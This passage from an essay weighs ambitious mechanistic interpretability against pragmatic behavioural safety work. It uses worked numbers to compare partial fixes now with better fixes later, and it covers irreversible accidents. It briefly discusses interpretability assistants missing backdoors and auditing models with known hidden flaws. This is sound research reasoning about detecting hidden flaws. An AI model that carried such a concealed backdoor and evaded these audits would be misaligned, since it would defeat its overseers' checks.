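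A commenter on Gao's essay explains why it might be. To be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, a researcher has to account for the whole network, because hidden structure elsewhere could change the answer. If the researcher settles for a good but uncertain answer, the work starts to resemble pragmatic research. The commenter still wants ambitious research to continue, because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

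The medical cases suggest that a safe fix may require much less than full understanding. To avoid the mistake with limes, the navy needed to know which substance prevented scurvy, but not how the body uses it to make collagen. But partial understanding can mislead, as it misled the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide. Gao's argument is therefore a reason to find out what a fix depends on, which researchers can sometimes do by varying the conditions of a test.

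*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, proposes training an AI assistant to interpret other models. The assistant would learn from a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting its behaviour from its activations. In one version, the first half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts that people can read, and the second half answers a person's questions using only that list. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, but it isn't clear that they would do the same for a human team studying circuits by hand.

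The proposal combines Gao's interest in the whole network with DeepMind's insistence on measurable tasks. Developers would then need to establish whether the assistant, rather than the model, can be trusted. An assistant could predict ordinary behaviour very well and still miss a backdoor that never appeared in its training, so they would have to test it on models with known hidden flaws, as in an auditing game.

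OpenAI's leaders may be growing more interested in ambitious work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that the company had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who wrote *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

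### A partial fix now or a better one later

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what these experts would have to agree on. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 cases of harm a year. A partial fix that nobody understands would prevent 30% of them, starting today. A better fix, based on knowledge of the mechanism, would prevent 90%, but it would take three years to develop and might never work. The company is planning ten years ahead.

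If using the partial fix doesn't affect the search for a better one, delaying the partial fix achieves nothing and allows 900 extra cases, 300 a year for three years. Goldberger, for example, could give orphans milk and keep looking for the missing vitamin.

Delay can make sense only if it improves the chance of finding the better fix, perhaps because the same staff would have to work on both. If the better fix arrives, it prevents 600 more cases a year than the partial one for the remaining seven years, or 4,200 in total. Let *d* be the increase in the chance of finding it. Delay is then worthwhile if

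4,200 × *d* > 900

which means that *d* must be more than about 21 percentage points. If delay raises the chance from 40% to 50%, the company gains 420 cases on average and loses 900. If it raises the chance from 20% to 50%, the gain is 1,260 and waiting is the better choice. The yearly amount of harm does not affect the threshold. Doubling it to 2,000 cases doubles both sides.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the fixes last. Suppose a new kind of AI replaces the chatbot after five years and neither fix works on it. The better fix then has only two useful years, so delay has to raise the chance of finding it by 75 percentage points. That is roughly DeepMind's reason for preferring work that produces results soon. Suppose instead that the partial fix stops working after five years but the better one carries over, as Gao expects of real understanding. The better fix is then worth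 5,700 cases, and the threshold falls to about 16 points. Much of the disagreement between Gao and the DeepMind team is about which of these futures is more likely.

### The next researcher

Companies can usually use a safeguard while they study it, because adding an instruction or a filter does not usually occupy a whole interpretability team. They have to choose between the two when they decide what a new hire will work on or how to spend another million dollars.

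Suppose the company in the example is already using the partial fix and has a 40% chance of finding the better one. A new researcher who works on behaviour could improve the partial fix from 30% to 32%, preventing 20 more cases a year. That adds up to 60 cases in the first three years. The next seven years add 84 on average, because there is a 40% chance that the better fix will have made the improvement pointless, for a total of 144. If the same researcher worked on the mechanism instead and raised the chance of the better fix by 2 points, that would prevent 2% of 4,200, or 84 cases. Behavioural work would prevent more cases than that, but if the researcher could raise the chance by 4 points, mechanistic work would prevent more, with 168.

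The answer also changes as teams grow. After the company has hired twenty people to improve the partial fix, the next one might add only half a point (36 cases) instead of two points. The first person to study the mechanism might then be more valuable than the twenty-first person to test filters. Someone can therefore consistently think that behavioural work deserves most of the money and that the next researcher should work on interpretability. AI Frontiers calls for cutting spending on mechanistic work because that work has a poor record, but the record is only indirect evidence of what one more researcher would achieve with newer tools.

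Nobody knows how much one person raises the chance of understanding a leading model. Experts disagree most about this number, and their experience helps them least in estimating it, because no one has yet understood one of these models.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The example so far assumes that a company can count all harm each year and reduce it later. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an irreparable accident as bad as 100,000 ordinary cases, which adds the equivalent of 1,000 cases a year on average. If both fixes reduced the chance of an accident by the same percentages as they reduce ordinary harm, the threshold for delay would stay at about 21 points, but each year of delay would do more harm on average.

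But a partial fix chosen by counting common failures may do nothing about a rare one. Suppose only the better fix reduces the chance of an accident, and does so by 90%. It then prevents 1,500 more cases a year than the partial fix, or about 10,500 over seven years. Delay is now worthwhile if it raises the chance of finding the better fix by at least 9 points, so the increase from 40% to 50%, which was too small before, is enough. By working on the mechanism, the new researcher would raise that chance by 2 points and prevent an expected 210 cases, compared with 144 from behavioural work.

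A partial fix can do more harm than good if it removes the warning signs but not the danger. Suppose that after seeing fewer bad replies, the company gives the chatbot access to more systems, and the yearly chance of an accident rises to 1.5%. That adds 500 expected cases a year, while the fix prevents only 300. The company should still use the fix, but it should not give the chatbot more access just because bad replies have become rarer. It could also hold back the dangerous ability until it has better evidence, though this would delay the benefits as well as the risk.

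The 1% is the hardest number to defend, because a company can't wait for disasters to happen to estimate their probability. It has to rely on near misses, simulations and whatever it knows about how the model works.
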